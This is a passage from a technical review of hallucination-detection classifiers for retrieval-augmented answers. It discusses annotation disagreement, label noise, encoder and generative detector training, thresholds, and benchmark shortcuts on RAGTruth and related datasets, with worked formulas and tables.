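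The results may differ because the teams searched differently. Peisakhovsky and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's long lists of possible errors, which were likely to include some that people had missed. Seo and colleagues used models to judge whether whole statements had support. Language models tend to accept true claims that the source doesn't mention, so the disputed cases would include many claims that a person had flagged and a model had accepted. A review that starts from a model's disagreements with annotators will therefore find some kinds of annotator error more easily than others.

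Crowdworkers who labelled more examples were also more accurate, although Nahum and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had improved with practice or had been more careful from the start. None of these projects varied the tone of the answers, so their results don't show whether annotators are more likely to believe a claim when stated assertively.

### Disagreement that is not error

Some disputes about labels have no correct answer until someone makes a rule. Seo and colleagues traced 38% of the ambiguous statements to incomplete or indirect information in the document, such as when the document gives only a person's surname and the statement gives the full name. Another 30% had wording with more than one meaning, and 20% required knowledge that the document didn't supply, such as that the Red Devils are Manchester United. In 10%, it was unclear how precise a number had to be, such as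 whether "1000" is acceptable for 1000.3.

TRIVIA+ treats the missing first name as unsupported, but another dataset could reasonably use the opposite rule. A classifier trained on one would then score lower on the other, even if both groups of annotators followed their instructions perfectly.

Another option is to keep the disagreement in the data. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a competition that used 4,000 outputs from systems that translate text, paraphrase it or define words. Five people judged whether each output contained only information supported by a reference text. Reasonable inferences were allowed, so "my tie is blue" would count as supported if the reference said that the tie was the colour of the sky. The dataset gives each output's majority label and the share of annotators who saw a hallucination, which is 0.6 if three of the five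 did.

The annotators were split on 29% to 32% of the outputs. In one case, they disagreed over whether "cigarette" can mean anything that people smoke or only something containing tobacco. Mickus and colleagues take such cases as tentative evidence that hallucination is a matter of degree, but they note that five votes per output are too few to be sure.

Careless mistakes could produce a similar number of splits. Suppose that every output had one clear answer and that each annotator independently gave it 77% of the time, the accuracy measured for TRIVIA+. The chance of a three-to-two vote would be:

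10 × 0.77³ × 0.23² + 10 × 0.77² × 0.23³ = 0.31

To check for carelessness, Mickus and colleagues reviewed 200 judgements by ten annotators, including the five who had finished fastest. They could reconstruct a sensible reason for every judgement. This makes random clicking unlikely, but an annotator with a sensible reason may still have missed something.

Discussion is a better way to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. The two researchers on Nahum's team agreed on 75.7% of their examples before discussing them and on 93.2% afterwards, so discussion resolved most of their disagreements. In the study by Seo and colleagues, 159 of the 344 cases remained ambiguous after a second round of review. However, one person in a discussion may simply give way to the other.

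Graded labels also change how a classifier is scored. SHROOM ranked its entrants by how often they matched the majority label and broke ties with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the classifier's scores with the order of the annotators' vote shares. Suppose four outputs have vote shares of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and a classifier scores them 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags none of the outputs and gets two of the four majority labels wrong.

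Split votes limited how accurately any classifier could predict the majority labels. A classifier that got every clear output right and guessed on the roughly 30% with split votes would be right about 85% of the time. Mickus and colleagues found that the best entries' scores were consistent with random guessing on the harder outputs.

A classifier can also learn from vote shares directly. If p is the share of annotators who saw a hallucination and s is the classifier's score, training can minimise the usual loss for a yes-or-no question:

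L = −[p log s + (1 − p) log(1 − s)]

When p is 0.6, the loss is lowest at s = 0.6. If the majority vote replaces p with 1, training on the same output pushes s towards 1, as if all five annotators had agreed.

Mu-SHROOM, a later competition, applies the same idea to spans and records what share of the annotators marked each one, so no one has to pick a single correct boundary for every error. The extra votes cost money, though. If two readings of a RAGTruth response cost $2.50, five cost $6.25.

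### What wrong labels do to a classifier

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by adding them to TRIVIA+ in four ways. In one version, a language model labelled the answers, and 25% of its labels were wrong. The other three versions each had 15% wrong labels. For "dissenting annotators", the researchers picked annotators at random and used all of their labels that differed from the final ones. For "dissenting labels", they picked individual labels that differed from the final ones, from any annotator. For "random flips", they reversed labels regardless of the annotators' votes.

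They first used these labels to score detectors, then to train detectors. The few-shot judge is a general language model with three labelled examples in its prompt. The classifier is Mistral-7B, fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled answers. All figures are F1 scores, and the last column is scored against clean labels.

| Labels | Few-shot judge scored on them | Classifier scored on them | Classifier trained on them |
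|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.692 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Made by a language model | 0.929 | 0.708 | 0.643 |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.638 |
| Dissenting labels | 0.636 | 0.612 | 0.632 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.631 |

The few-shot judge scores very well on the labels made by a language model because it makes many of the same mistakes as that model. These labels are 74.9% accurate, exactly as accurate as the judge without examples in its prompt, and Chen and colleagues give no score for that judge on them. The labels are therefore probably that judge's own answers, and the few-shot judge is nearly the same system. The classifier appears to be 22 points worse than the few-shot judge on these labels, but the difference is only 3 points on clean labels.

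Random flips have the opposite effect, because they are unrelated to the detector's own mistakes. If a detector's true accuracy is a, its expected accuracy on labels with 15% random flips is:

0.85a + 0.15(1 − a)

The few-shot judge's true accuracy is 73.8%, so the formula gives 66.7%. The measured figure was 65.6%.

Wrong training labels did less damage. The classifier's F1 fell two to three points, from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The few-shot judge lost less than one point because it uses only a few labelled examples.

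In their introduction, Chen and colleagues single out systematic noise, rather than random noise, as a significant obstacle to detection. The F1 scores after training don't support that distinction. Random flips did as much harm as any other kind of noise, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge when discussing the results that there was no significant difference. Accuracy gives the claim some support. It was 72.7% with clean training labels and 73.2% with random flips, but between 68.4% and 70.1% with the three systematic kinds. These differences are small and come from one dataset and one classifier, so they don't settle which kind of noise is worse.

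Correcting the training labels can recover some of the loss. Nahum and colleagues reversed training labels that conflicted with confident predictions from GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and the resulting classifiers improved by up to 4%. Reversing randomly chosen labels did not produce this gain. But the same two models had also helped correct the test labels, so part of the improvement may come from training the classifier to match their predictions.

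## How is the classifier built and trained?

Once the labels exist, a developer chooses a pretrained language model, the form of its output and a loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce. Most hallucination classifiers that read text give the whole answer a single score, score every word, or write out the wrong passages.

### One score for the whole answer

An encoder is a language model of the BERT family that reads a whole text at once and outputs numbers, not prose. To check an answer, a program joins the source and the answer into one sequence, with a marker between them, and splits the sequence into tokens. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on every other token. In the ultrasound example, the vector for "20" in the answer can therefore reflect the "24" in the passage. A small final layer takes the vector h of a marker at the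 start of the sequence and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b together with the encoder's own weights.

Many developers start from an encoder already trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Large public datasets exist for this task, and its three labels correspond to the ones used for hallucinations. "Supports" means faithful, "contradicts" means conflict, and "leaves open" means baseless information. In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) took a version of the encoder DeBERTa already trained on more than 800,000 NLI pairs. They trained it further on a competition's training data, about 3,600 labelled claims from AI-written answers to scientific questions.

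A model with three labels has three raw outputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, which a formula called softmax turns into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the classifier assigns 0.2 to "supported", 0.1 to "contradicted" and 0.7 to "unverifiable", and the correct label is "unverifiable". The loss is then −log 0.7, or about 0.357. An operator who needs a single hallucination score can use one minus the probability of "supported", which is 0.8 in this example.

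Training the whole encoder worked better than leaving it unchanged and adding a second classifier. Galimzianova and colleagues tested the second approach by passing DeBERTa's three probabilities, along with a measure of similarity between the claim and the reference, to a simpler classifier. The best version reached an F1 of 0.51, averaged over the three labels in proportion to their frequency, while direct training reached 0.58. All the encoders they compared had already been trained on NLI, so the results don't show how much that training contributed.

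In *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) used encoders trained on natural language inference (NLI) in two successive stages. They found it valuable to combine public datasets with a small amount of data from the subject area where the classifier would be used.

### A score for every token

A token classifier applies the final layer to each token's vector, so each token of the answer gets its own score. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes a complete system of this kind, trained on RAGTruth. The system uses ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder that can process 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 512 for the original BERT. RAGTruth examples average 801 tokens, including source, question and answer, so the original BERT would have had to truncate most of them. Kovács and Recski set the limit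 at 4,096 tokens, which is enough for the longest example, at 2,632 tokens.

The input consists of the source passages, the question and the answer, in that order. Each answer token is labelled 1 if it lies inside a span that RAGTruth's annotators marked as hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. Source and question tokens have no label and don't count towards the loss. The source and question make up about three quarters of the words in an average RAGTruth example, so labelling their tokens as supported would make hallucinated tokens about four times as rare.

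For an answer of n tokens with labels y and scores s, the loss is the average cross-entropy:

L = −(1/n) × Σ [y_i log s_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − s_i)]

Only one of the two terms counts for each token, because y is either 0 or 1. Take a business overview that offers "takeout and delivery" where the record lists only takeout, and suppose the classifier gives these (invented) scores:

| Token | Label | Score | Loss |
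|---|---|---|---|
| offers | 0 | 0.1 | −log 0.9 = 0.105 |
| takeout | 0 | 0.2 | −log 0.8 = 0.223 |
| and | 1 | 0.7 | −log 0.7 = 0.357 |
| delivery | 1 | 0.9 | −log 0.9 = 0.105 |
| . | 0 | 0.3 | −log 0.7 = 0.357 |

The five losses add up to 1.147, so the mean loss is 0.229. A confident mistake raises the mean much more than a hesitant one. If "delivery" had a score of 0.1, its loss would be 2.303 and the mean would rise to 0.669.

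After each batch of examples, training changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's raw output (the number before σ) is proportional to s − y. Here the gradient is −0.1 for "delivery", so training raises that score a little, and 0.3 for the full stop, so training lowers that score by more.

Kovács and Recski trained in batches of eight examples, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, for six epochs, or passes through the data. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the model's weights, and a small one preserves most of what the encoder learned in pretraining. RAGTruth's training portion has 15,090 answers, so six passes make about 11,300 updates. They trained two models, with 150 million and 396 million weights, on a single graphics processor.

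They kept the saved copy of the model with the best token-level F1, but they don't say which data they used to choose it. RAGTruth has no official development set. If they used test answers to choose it, the published scores are slightly too high.

The program joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into spans. In the example, "and" and "delivery" form one flagged span. A single low score in the middle of an error would split it into two spans, which matters little for an F1 that counts characters but would make a count of errors too high. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* counts tokens in its F1 instead, so a short word has as much influence as a long one.

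LettuceDetect's encoder had no NLI training, but it scored well above Luna, an earlier detector with NLI training. LettuceDetect learned from the same corpus that supplied the test, while Luna learned from GPT-4's labels on a different collection of questions, so the result doesn't show that NLI training is useless.

Token scores can also come from a comparison with specific words in the source. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, hide part of the answer and have ModernBERT look for the source words that best match the gap. Their idea is that a reader can predict faithful words from the source but not invented ones. The confidence c measures how well the gap matches its best counterpart, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the loss for a hidden span is:

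- max(0, c − 0.8) if the span is hallucinated
- max(0, 1.4 − c) if it is faithful

A faithful span with a confidence of 1.1 has a loss of 0.3, and a hallucinated span with a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0. In use, the program hides one token at a time and flags that token if the confidence is below 0.68.

This method also shows the reader which source word it matched, but it handles contradictions poorly. In a manual check of 700 words, it misjudged 32 of the 41 words that conflicted with the source, but only 12 of the 71 that had no basis in it. A conflicting word usually has a close counterpart in the source, such as a different number in the same sentence, which probably makes a confident match easy to find.

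### Writing out the errors

A generative detector is a language model that reads the source and the answer and writes a list of the hallucinated passages, or an empty list if it finds none. Niu and colleagues built theirs by training all the weights of Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth for one epoch, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The target text is the annotators' list. If its tokens are t₁ to t_m, the loss is again cross-entropy, now over the next token to write:

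L = −(1/m) × Σ log P(t_k | instructions, source, answer, t₁ … t_(k−1))

A program then searches the answer for each listed passage to find its position. The search fails if the model changed a word while copying, and the result is ambiguous if the passage occurs twice. The output also contains no score, so a developer can't adjust a threshold without first deriving a score, for instance from the probability of an empty list.

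The same design can produce more than a list. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model to write the type of error, the wrong words and a corrected answer in one pass. They used about 90,000 training examples, most of them machine-made. They also trained a version that only answers whether there is a hallucination, and they describe a trade-off between accuracy and extra functions. The evidence for this trade-off is mixed, since the simpler version did better on three of six outside test sets and worse on the other three, though on one of those the difference was only 0.2 points.

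Cross-entropy is an awkward measure for spans. If the annotators marked "and delivery" and the model starts its list with "takeout and delivery", the loss treats the first token like any other wrong token, even though an operator would consider the two spans nearly equivalent.

One alternative is preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of outputs, one better than the other. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a better output y⁺ and a worse output y⁻ is:

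L = −log σ(β [log(P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻))])

P is the probability the model currently gives an output, P₀ is the probability it gave that output before this stage, and β sets how strongly the pairs count. The loss falls as the better output becomes more likely relative to the worse one. For a detector, the better output could be the list with "and delivery" and the worse one an empty list.

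RAG-HAT, a 2024 detector based on Llama-3-8B, describes each error it finds. These descriptions guide the correction of hallucinated answers. DPO then uses pairs of hallucinated and corrected answers to train a generator to make fewer errors. Kovács and Recski credit DPO with RAG-HAT's high score, but this is probably a mistake, because DPO trains the generator rather than the detector.

### Rewards for finding the right words

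Reinforcement learning can train a generative detector directly on the span measure. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write out its reasoning and then list the hallucinated spans. The reward is the character-level F1 between the model's list and the annotators' spans, or 1 if both are empty. If the model lists "takeout and delivery" and the annotators marked only "and delivery", precision is 12 of 20 characters and recall is 100%, so the reward is 0.75. Nobody has to label the reasoning, because the reward depends only on the final list.

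The model writes several outputs for each example. Training then makes an output more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward R with the others in the group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Su and colleagues found that this method favours empty lists. A small invented case shows why. The model writes four outputs for a clean answer and four for a hallucinated one:

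| Answer | Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Empty list (three times) | 1 | +0.58 each |
| Clean | A span | 0 | −1.73 |
| Hallucinated | Empty list | 0 | −0.58 |
| Hallucinated | A wrong span (twice) | 0 | −0.58 each |
| Hallucinated | A partly correct span | 0.4 | +1.73 |

Empty lists have an average advantage of +0.29, and lists with a span average −0.29. An empty list always gets the full reward on an answer with no hallucinations, while a span gets a reward only if it is in the right place. Over many updates the model flags less and less, so precision stays high while recall falls.

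Su and colleagues multiply the advantages for clean answers by 0.5, a value they chose on validation data. In the invented case, this shrinks the averages from ±0.29 to ±0.07. In their experiments, it raised recall from 47.3% to 51.2% but lowered precision by two points. Lowering the reward for a correct empty list from 1 to 0.5 wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would also halve and the advantages would stay the same.

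A different problem arises when every output for a difficult example gets zero reward, because all the advantages are then zero and the model learns nothing from that example. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds a larger teacher model that comments on the faulty reasoning and asks a guiding question without revealing the correct spans. The detector then tries again. The reward is averaged over all its attempts and shrinks with each extra one, which discourages the detector from learning to fail first in order to get a hint. After training, the detector runs without the teacher.

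Dong and colleagues divided RAGTruth's training answers into 5,090 for ordinary fine-tuning and 10,000 for reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning raised span-level F1 from 58.7% to 63.3%, but response-level F1 only from 84.7% to 84.8%. The detector therefore improved much more at marking the hallucinated words than at deciding whether an answer contains an error. They ran each full training only once, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

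*HARPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Adding span labels to a detector trained on response-level rewards raised its span-level F1 from 44.4% to 50.4% and its response-level F1 from 77.4% to 78.1%. On question-answering spans, however, ordinary fine-tuning still scored higher, 61.3% against 53.6%. Span rewards also need reliable span labels. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses a right-or-wrong reward because the small model that generates its training errors can't mark them accurately.

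### From token scores to a verdict on the answer

An operator often needs one decision per answer, even if the classifier scores tokens. Three simple rules give very different results. Suppose that an answer of 150 tokens has one error, with two tokens at 0.9 and the rest at 0.01, and that a clean answer has 150 tokens at 0.01:

| Rule for the answer score | Answer with one error | Clean answer |
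|---|---|---|
| Highest token score | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Average token score | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 − product of all (1 − s) | 0.998 | 0.78 |

Averaging the token scores almost hides the error. The product rule treats the scores as independent probabilities, so small scores combine into a near-certain prediction of hallucination. Taking the highest score works best here, and is the same as flagging an answer whenever any of its tokens scores above the threshold.

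That rule still makes false alarms more likely in long answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction f of clean sentences and its mistakes are independent, the share of clean n-sentence answers that it flags is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of truthful sentences, and an answer is flagged if any of its sentences is. If the errors are independent, about 5% of truthful answers with five sentences will be flagged, and 18% of those with 20. To keep the rate at 5% for 20-sentence answers, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 0.26% of truthful sentences. In practice, its errors tend to cluster in the same difficult answers, so the share of truthful answers flagged is lower than this calculation gives.

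Niu and colleagues found that longer answers also generally contain more hallucinated spans, so some of the extra flags are correct. But a classifier can also learn to treat length itself as a warning sign. A developer can check for this by comparing false-alarm rates on short and long answers without hallucinations.

### Sources that don't fit

When a source is too long for the encoder, a developer can cut it into chunks and compare the answer with each one. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) split the source and the answer into non-overlapping windows of 320 tokens. Two NLI models, which they leave unchanged, score the pairs of windows. The program takes the highest and the average of these scores and adds simple measures such as text length and shared wording. A small classifier then learns from these numbers alone, so training takes little compute.

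Taking the highest support score works when a single chunk contains all the evidence for a claim, but fails when the evidence is spread across chunks. Suppose one chunk contains the fact that a doctor joined a clinic in 2010, and another, several pages later, the fact that she left after six years. The claim that she left in 2016 is faithful, but neither chunk supports it alone, so the classifier wrongly flags it. Overlapping windows would help with a sentence cut in half at a boundary, but not with two facts that are pages apart. Goswami and Kurra acknowledge that their windows can't detect inconsistencies that cross a boundary, and they attribute weaker results on dialogue to the fixed windows.

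Splitting a source into more chunks also gives the classifier more chances to find support for an invented claim by mistake. At roughly four characters per token, the average TRIVIA+ source splits into about eight chunks and the longest into about 74. If each chunk had an independent 1% chance of seeming to support an invented claim, the classifier would miss about 8% of such claims with eight chunks and 52% with 74.

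An encoder with a longer limit avoids some of this, but the longest TRIVIA+ source, at about 23,500 tokens, exceeds even ModernBERT's limit of 8,192. LettuceDetect accepts 4,096 tokens, but its RAGTruth training examples were no longer than 2,632, so its accuracy on longer inputs needs a separate test.

### When few words are wrong

Most words in most answers are correct. In the question-answering and summarization data that Yamada and Arase used for training, only 5.9% of characters lay inside a hallucinated span. A classifier that never flagged anything would label about 94% of the characters correctly, so training with plain cross-entropy strongly pushes a classifier toward low scores.

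One remedy is to multiply the loss on hallucinated tokens by a weight W:

L = −(1/n) × Σ [W y_i log s_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − s_i)]

A weight of about 16 would give the two classes equal influence at a share of 5.9%. However, weighting changes the meaning of the scores. If a token's true chance of being hallucinated is p, the loss is lowest at:

s = Wp / (Wp + 1 − p)

When W is 16 and p is 5.9%, s is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag tokens that are no more likely than average to be hallucinated. Goswami and Kurra weight the classes equally and then calibrate the scores by fitting a curve that converts them back into realistic probabilities.

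Another remedy is to show the model hallucinated examples more often. Yamada and Arase gave hallucinated spans priority when choosing which spans to hide, which raised their share of the hidden spans to 27%. They also doubled the loss on hard cases, such as a hallucinated span that the model matched confidently to the source. However, the model may memorise a small set of errors if it sees them repeatedly.

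### Keeping each source on one side of the split

RAGTruth has six answers for every source, and these often share facts and even mistakes. If five of them were in the training data and the sixth in the test data, a classifier could memorize that "delivery" was wrong for a particular restaurant without comparing the answer with the source. Its accuracy on the test would then be higher than its accuracy on new restaurants.

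Niu and colleagues split the data by input so that no input had answers in both the training and test sets. They drew 150 inputs at random from each task for the test set and put all six answers to each input there, 2,700 answers in total. If they had instead drawn 15% of the answers at random, more than 99.9% of the test answers would have shared an input with at least one training answer.

Developers need a third portion, the validation or development set, for choosing settings such as the number of epochs. Yamada and Arase took 800 answers from RAGTruth's training data for this and another 1,000 for setting the threshold. They drew both sets at random by answer, so nearly every answer in them shares its source with an answer in the training data. This overlap does not inflate their final scores, because the test set is separate, but settings that suit familiar sources may not be the best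 ones for new sources.

A validation set can also be too easy. The DeBERTa model of Galimzianova and colleagues had an F1 of 0.75 on a held-out tenth of the training data, but 0.58 on the competition's leaderboard. For more than half of the training claims, a language model and the first expert had agreed on the label. The test set was harder because its claims had needed further experts.

### Choosing the threshold

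A developer can usually improve on the default threshold of 0.5 by trying several values on validation data. Suppose ten validation answers have these scores, with the four hallucinated ones in bold: **0.95**, **0.85**, 0.70, **0.60**, 0.45, **0.40**, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
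| 0.35 | 6 | 67% | 100% | 80% |

The lowest threshold gives the best F1, but a third of its flags are false alarms. To limit false alarms, Goswami and Kurra choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with at least 70% precision. That rule would select 0.50 here. In their own data, it selected 0.377 for summaries, 0.395 for question answering and 0.421 for dialogue.

They trained the classifier on four fifths of the data and scored the remaining fifth, repeating this until every example had a score from a classifier that had not been trained on it. But they then used the same scores and labels to fit the calibration curve, choose the threshold and report the results. This makes the reported figures optimistic, though probably not by much, since fitting only a curve and one threshold allows little overfitting.

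A classifier can also pass an answer to a person, instead of giving a verdict, when its score falls in a middle range. When Goswami and Kurra set aside the roughly 10% of summaries with the least certain scores, precision on the rest rose from 71% to 80%. A threshold chosen this way is reliable only while the answers being checked resemble the validation set, particularly in how common hallucinations are.

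## How accurate is it on the dataset it was trained on, and what has it learned?

The best classifiers from 2026 reach an F1 of about 85% at detecting which RAGTruth answers contain hallucinations, and 63% at finding the exact hallucinated words. Dong and colleagues' detector, SOPO, has the highest score for finding the exact words. On whole answers, a 7-billion-weight model from *Hallucination Self-Play* does about as well as SOPO. Its developers fine-tuned it on RAGTruth and then trained it further on errors written by a second model. Pooling its results across tasks gives an F1 of 85.2%, while the paper itself reports a score for each task and their average.

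The table shows F1 scores on RAGTruth's test set, in percent. All columns except the last are response-level.

| Classifier | Question answering | Business overviews | Summaries | All answers | Spans, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (2024) | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| RAG-HAT (2024) | 74.8 | 91.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 | – |
| LettuceDetect-large (2025) | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 | 79.2 | 58.9 |
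| Self-play, Qwen2.5-7B (2026) | 77.4 | 91.5 | 72.5 | 85.2 | – |
| SOPO, Qwen3-4B (2026) | 72.7 | 92.0 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 63.3 |
| Flagging every answer | 30.2 | 78.3 | 37.0 | 51.8 | – |

The published recall figures imply that 943 of the 2,700 test answers are labelled hallucinated. SOPO catches about 772 of them, misses 171 and wrongly flags about 105 of the 1,757 clean answers. These counts depend on labels that miss many errors. LettuceDetect's F1 is only 68.1% when measured against the labels that Yu and colleagues corrected.

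Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When Dong and colleagues resampled the test answers, even closely related detectors had to differ by about 1.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Much of the progress since 2024 probably comes from better base models. Ordinary fine-tuning, without self-play or reinforcement learning, already gives about 84% with Qwen2.5-7B and 84.7% with Qwen3-4B.

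### Summaries and subtle errors

SOPO scores 20 points lower on summaries than on business overviews, and LettuceDetect scores 29 points lower. Part of this gap arises because hallucinations occur in 64% of the test overviews but only 23% of the summaries, which lowers precision on the summaries.

This effect would disappear if half the answers in each task were hallucinated and each detector kept its present catch rate and false-alarm rate. SOPO's F1 would be 89% on overviews, 79% on question answering and 76% on summaries. LettuceDetect's would be 85%, 82% and 68%. Summaries would still be the hardest task for both, but the gap between summaries and overviews would shrink to 13 points for SOPO and 18 for LettuceDetect.

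One likely reason is that models often make the same mistakes in the overviews, such as treating an unknown value as "no". Every overview draws on the same few fields of a business record, while a summary can be wrong about anything in a news article. The training data also contain about 3,700 hallucinated overviews but only 1,500 hallucinated summaries.

The pattern is similar for spans. SOPO's span-level F1 is 66.0% on overviews, 63.9% on question answering and 55.7% on summaries. LettuceDetect, which has a tenth as many weights, scores slightly higher than SOPO on question answering (64.4%) but only 44.6% on summaries, where it finds 35% of the characters that annotators marked.

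Niu and colleagues also found that their Llama-2-13B classifier caught a larger share of evident errors than of subtle ones. They could measure only recall for each kind of error. The classifier marks words without naming the kind of error, so there is no way to sort its false alarms by kind.

### What a pooled score measures

A pooled score treats the answers from all three tasks as one set. Overviews make up 579 of the 943 hallucinated test answers, so they have the most influence on the score. RAG-HAT's F1 is 83.9% when pooled but 78.0% when *Hallucination Self-Play* averages the three task scores.

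Published comparisons sometimes mix pooled scores with averages of per-task scores. Dong and colleagues list an overall F1 of 83.1% for a detector called Grounded in Context beside pooled scores for other detectors. But Grounded in Context's overall precision and recall are exactly the averages of its scores on the three tasks, so its F1 isn't comparable with the others.

Pooling can also make a detector look good when it has learned little about hallucinations. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, built a rule that flags every business overview and nothing else. The rule had an AUC of 0.71 on answers from Llama-2-7B. Three published detectors, including ReDeEP, which had the best published results at the time, scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on the same answers.

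The rule does well because most of the pairs behind the AUC compare answers from different tasks. The paper's figures imply 226 hallucinated and 224 clean answers, distributed like this:

| | Hallucinated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Business overviews | 123 | 27 |
| Other tasks | 103 | 197 |

The rule ranks a pair correctly when the hallucinated answer is an overview and the clean one isn't, which happens in 123 × 197 of the 226 × 224 pairs, or 47.9%. It gets 5.5% of the pairs the wrong way round. The other 46.6% are ties, which count as half:

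AUC = 0.479 + 0.466 / 2 = 0.712

Within a single task, the rule is no better than guessing. ReDeEP wasn't much better. Its AUC was 0.73 across all tasks combined, but only 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on overviews, which is worse than guessing (0.5).

ReDeEP and the other two detectors use a model's internal activations as well as its text, but the flaw is in the scoring method, so it affects text classifiers too. A text classifier can easily identify the task because the prompts for overviews contain business records in JSON, a data format full of brackets and field names. The classifier could learn that JSON in the prompt usually means a hallucinated answer.

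The separate task scores rule out the simplest version of this worry, that the classifiers learned only to recognise the task. A classifier that had done so would have an F1 of 78.3% on overviews and zero on question answering and summaries. All the trained classifiers in the table score far above zero on those two tasks.

### Recognising the generator

Task scores don't remove a second shortcut, which is to recognise the model that wrote the answer. In RAGTruth, the four open models (three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral-7B) produced 6,857 of the 7,664 hallucinated answers. The following rules use only the task or the generator and never read the source. Their scores come from Niu and colleagues' counts for the whole corpus:

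| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer | 43.1% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Flag every business overview | 68.6% | 55.5% | 61.4% |
| Flag every answer from the four open models | 57.8% | 89.5% | 70.2% |
| Flag only the nine combinations of task and generator with the most hallucinations | 67.1% | 78.7% | 72.4% |

There are 18 combinations of task and generator. Scoring every answer by the hallucination rate of its combination gives an AUC of 0.84. That AUC would look respectable for a detector, but this method ignores the content of the answers. For example, it gives all Mistral summaries the same score.

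These figures can't be compared directly with the classifiers' scores, because hallucinations are rarer in the test set (35% of answers) than in the whole corpus (43%). Niu and colleagues report test-set rates of 10.9% for GPT-3.5 and 9.3% for GPT-4, so the two models account for 91 of the 943 hallucinated test answers. Flagging every answer from the open models would therefore give an F1 of 62% on the test set, well below the trained classifiers.

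On business overviews, though, knowing which model wrote the answer is nearly enough to predict whether it contains a hallucination. Across the whole corpus, flagging every overview from an open model has a precision of 89.4%, a recall of 86.8% and an F1 of 88.1%, compared with LettuceDetect's 90.5%, 86.7% and 88.5% on the test set. Based on the test set's counts, the rule's F1 there must be at least 83%, and it would be about 87% if GPT's errors are spread across tasks as they are in the whole corpus. A high score on overviews is therefore weak evidence that a classifier compares the answer with the record.

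The results on question answering and summaries provide better evidence. Even if the open models had made every error in the test set, flagging all their answers would give an F1 of only 42% on question answering and 51% on summaries. The classifiers in the table score 68% to 77% on question answering and 59% to 73% on summaries.

Different models' answers vary in length, layout and the phrases they use often. A classifier can learn these differences without being told which model wrote each answer, because training reinforces any cue that lowers the loss.

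An experiment by Niu and colleagues suggests that their classifier learned more than this. They took two answers to the same input, written by different models, and kept the one in which the classifier marked fewer spans. Both answers had the same task and source, and knowing which model wrote each one helped little because the models had similar hallucination rates.

| Share of chosen answers that were hallucinated | Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
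|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.4% | 9.8% |
| Always the better model | 51.8% | 9.3% |
| Fewer marked spans | 41.1% | 5.6% |

The classifier's choices were clearly better than always using the better model. A preference for shorter answers could explain part of the gain, since longer answers tend to contain more errors. The GPT result is also based on few cases, with about 25 instead of 42 hallucinated answers among 450.

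Span-level scores are harder to raise with such shortcuts, because knowing the task or the generator doesn't show which words are wrong. If 5.9% of characters are hallucinated, as in the question-answering and summarisation training data described earlier, marking every character gives an F1 of 11%. A classifier could still learn to mark phrases that are often wrong, such as "no outdoor seating", without checking the record.

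### Hiding the source

A more direct test is to measure how well a program does without the source. It then can't check whether the source supports the answer, so any success must come from other cues.

Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, ran this test on RAGTruth's question-answering part. Ranking answers by their length in characters gave an AUC of 0.72, and a simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the answer reached 0.73. Based on Niu and colleagues' counts, ranking answers by how often the model that wrote them hallucinates would also give about 0.73, so the classifier may have learned little beyond the models' habits.

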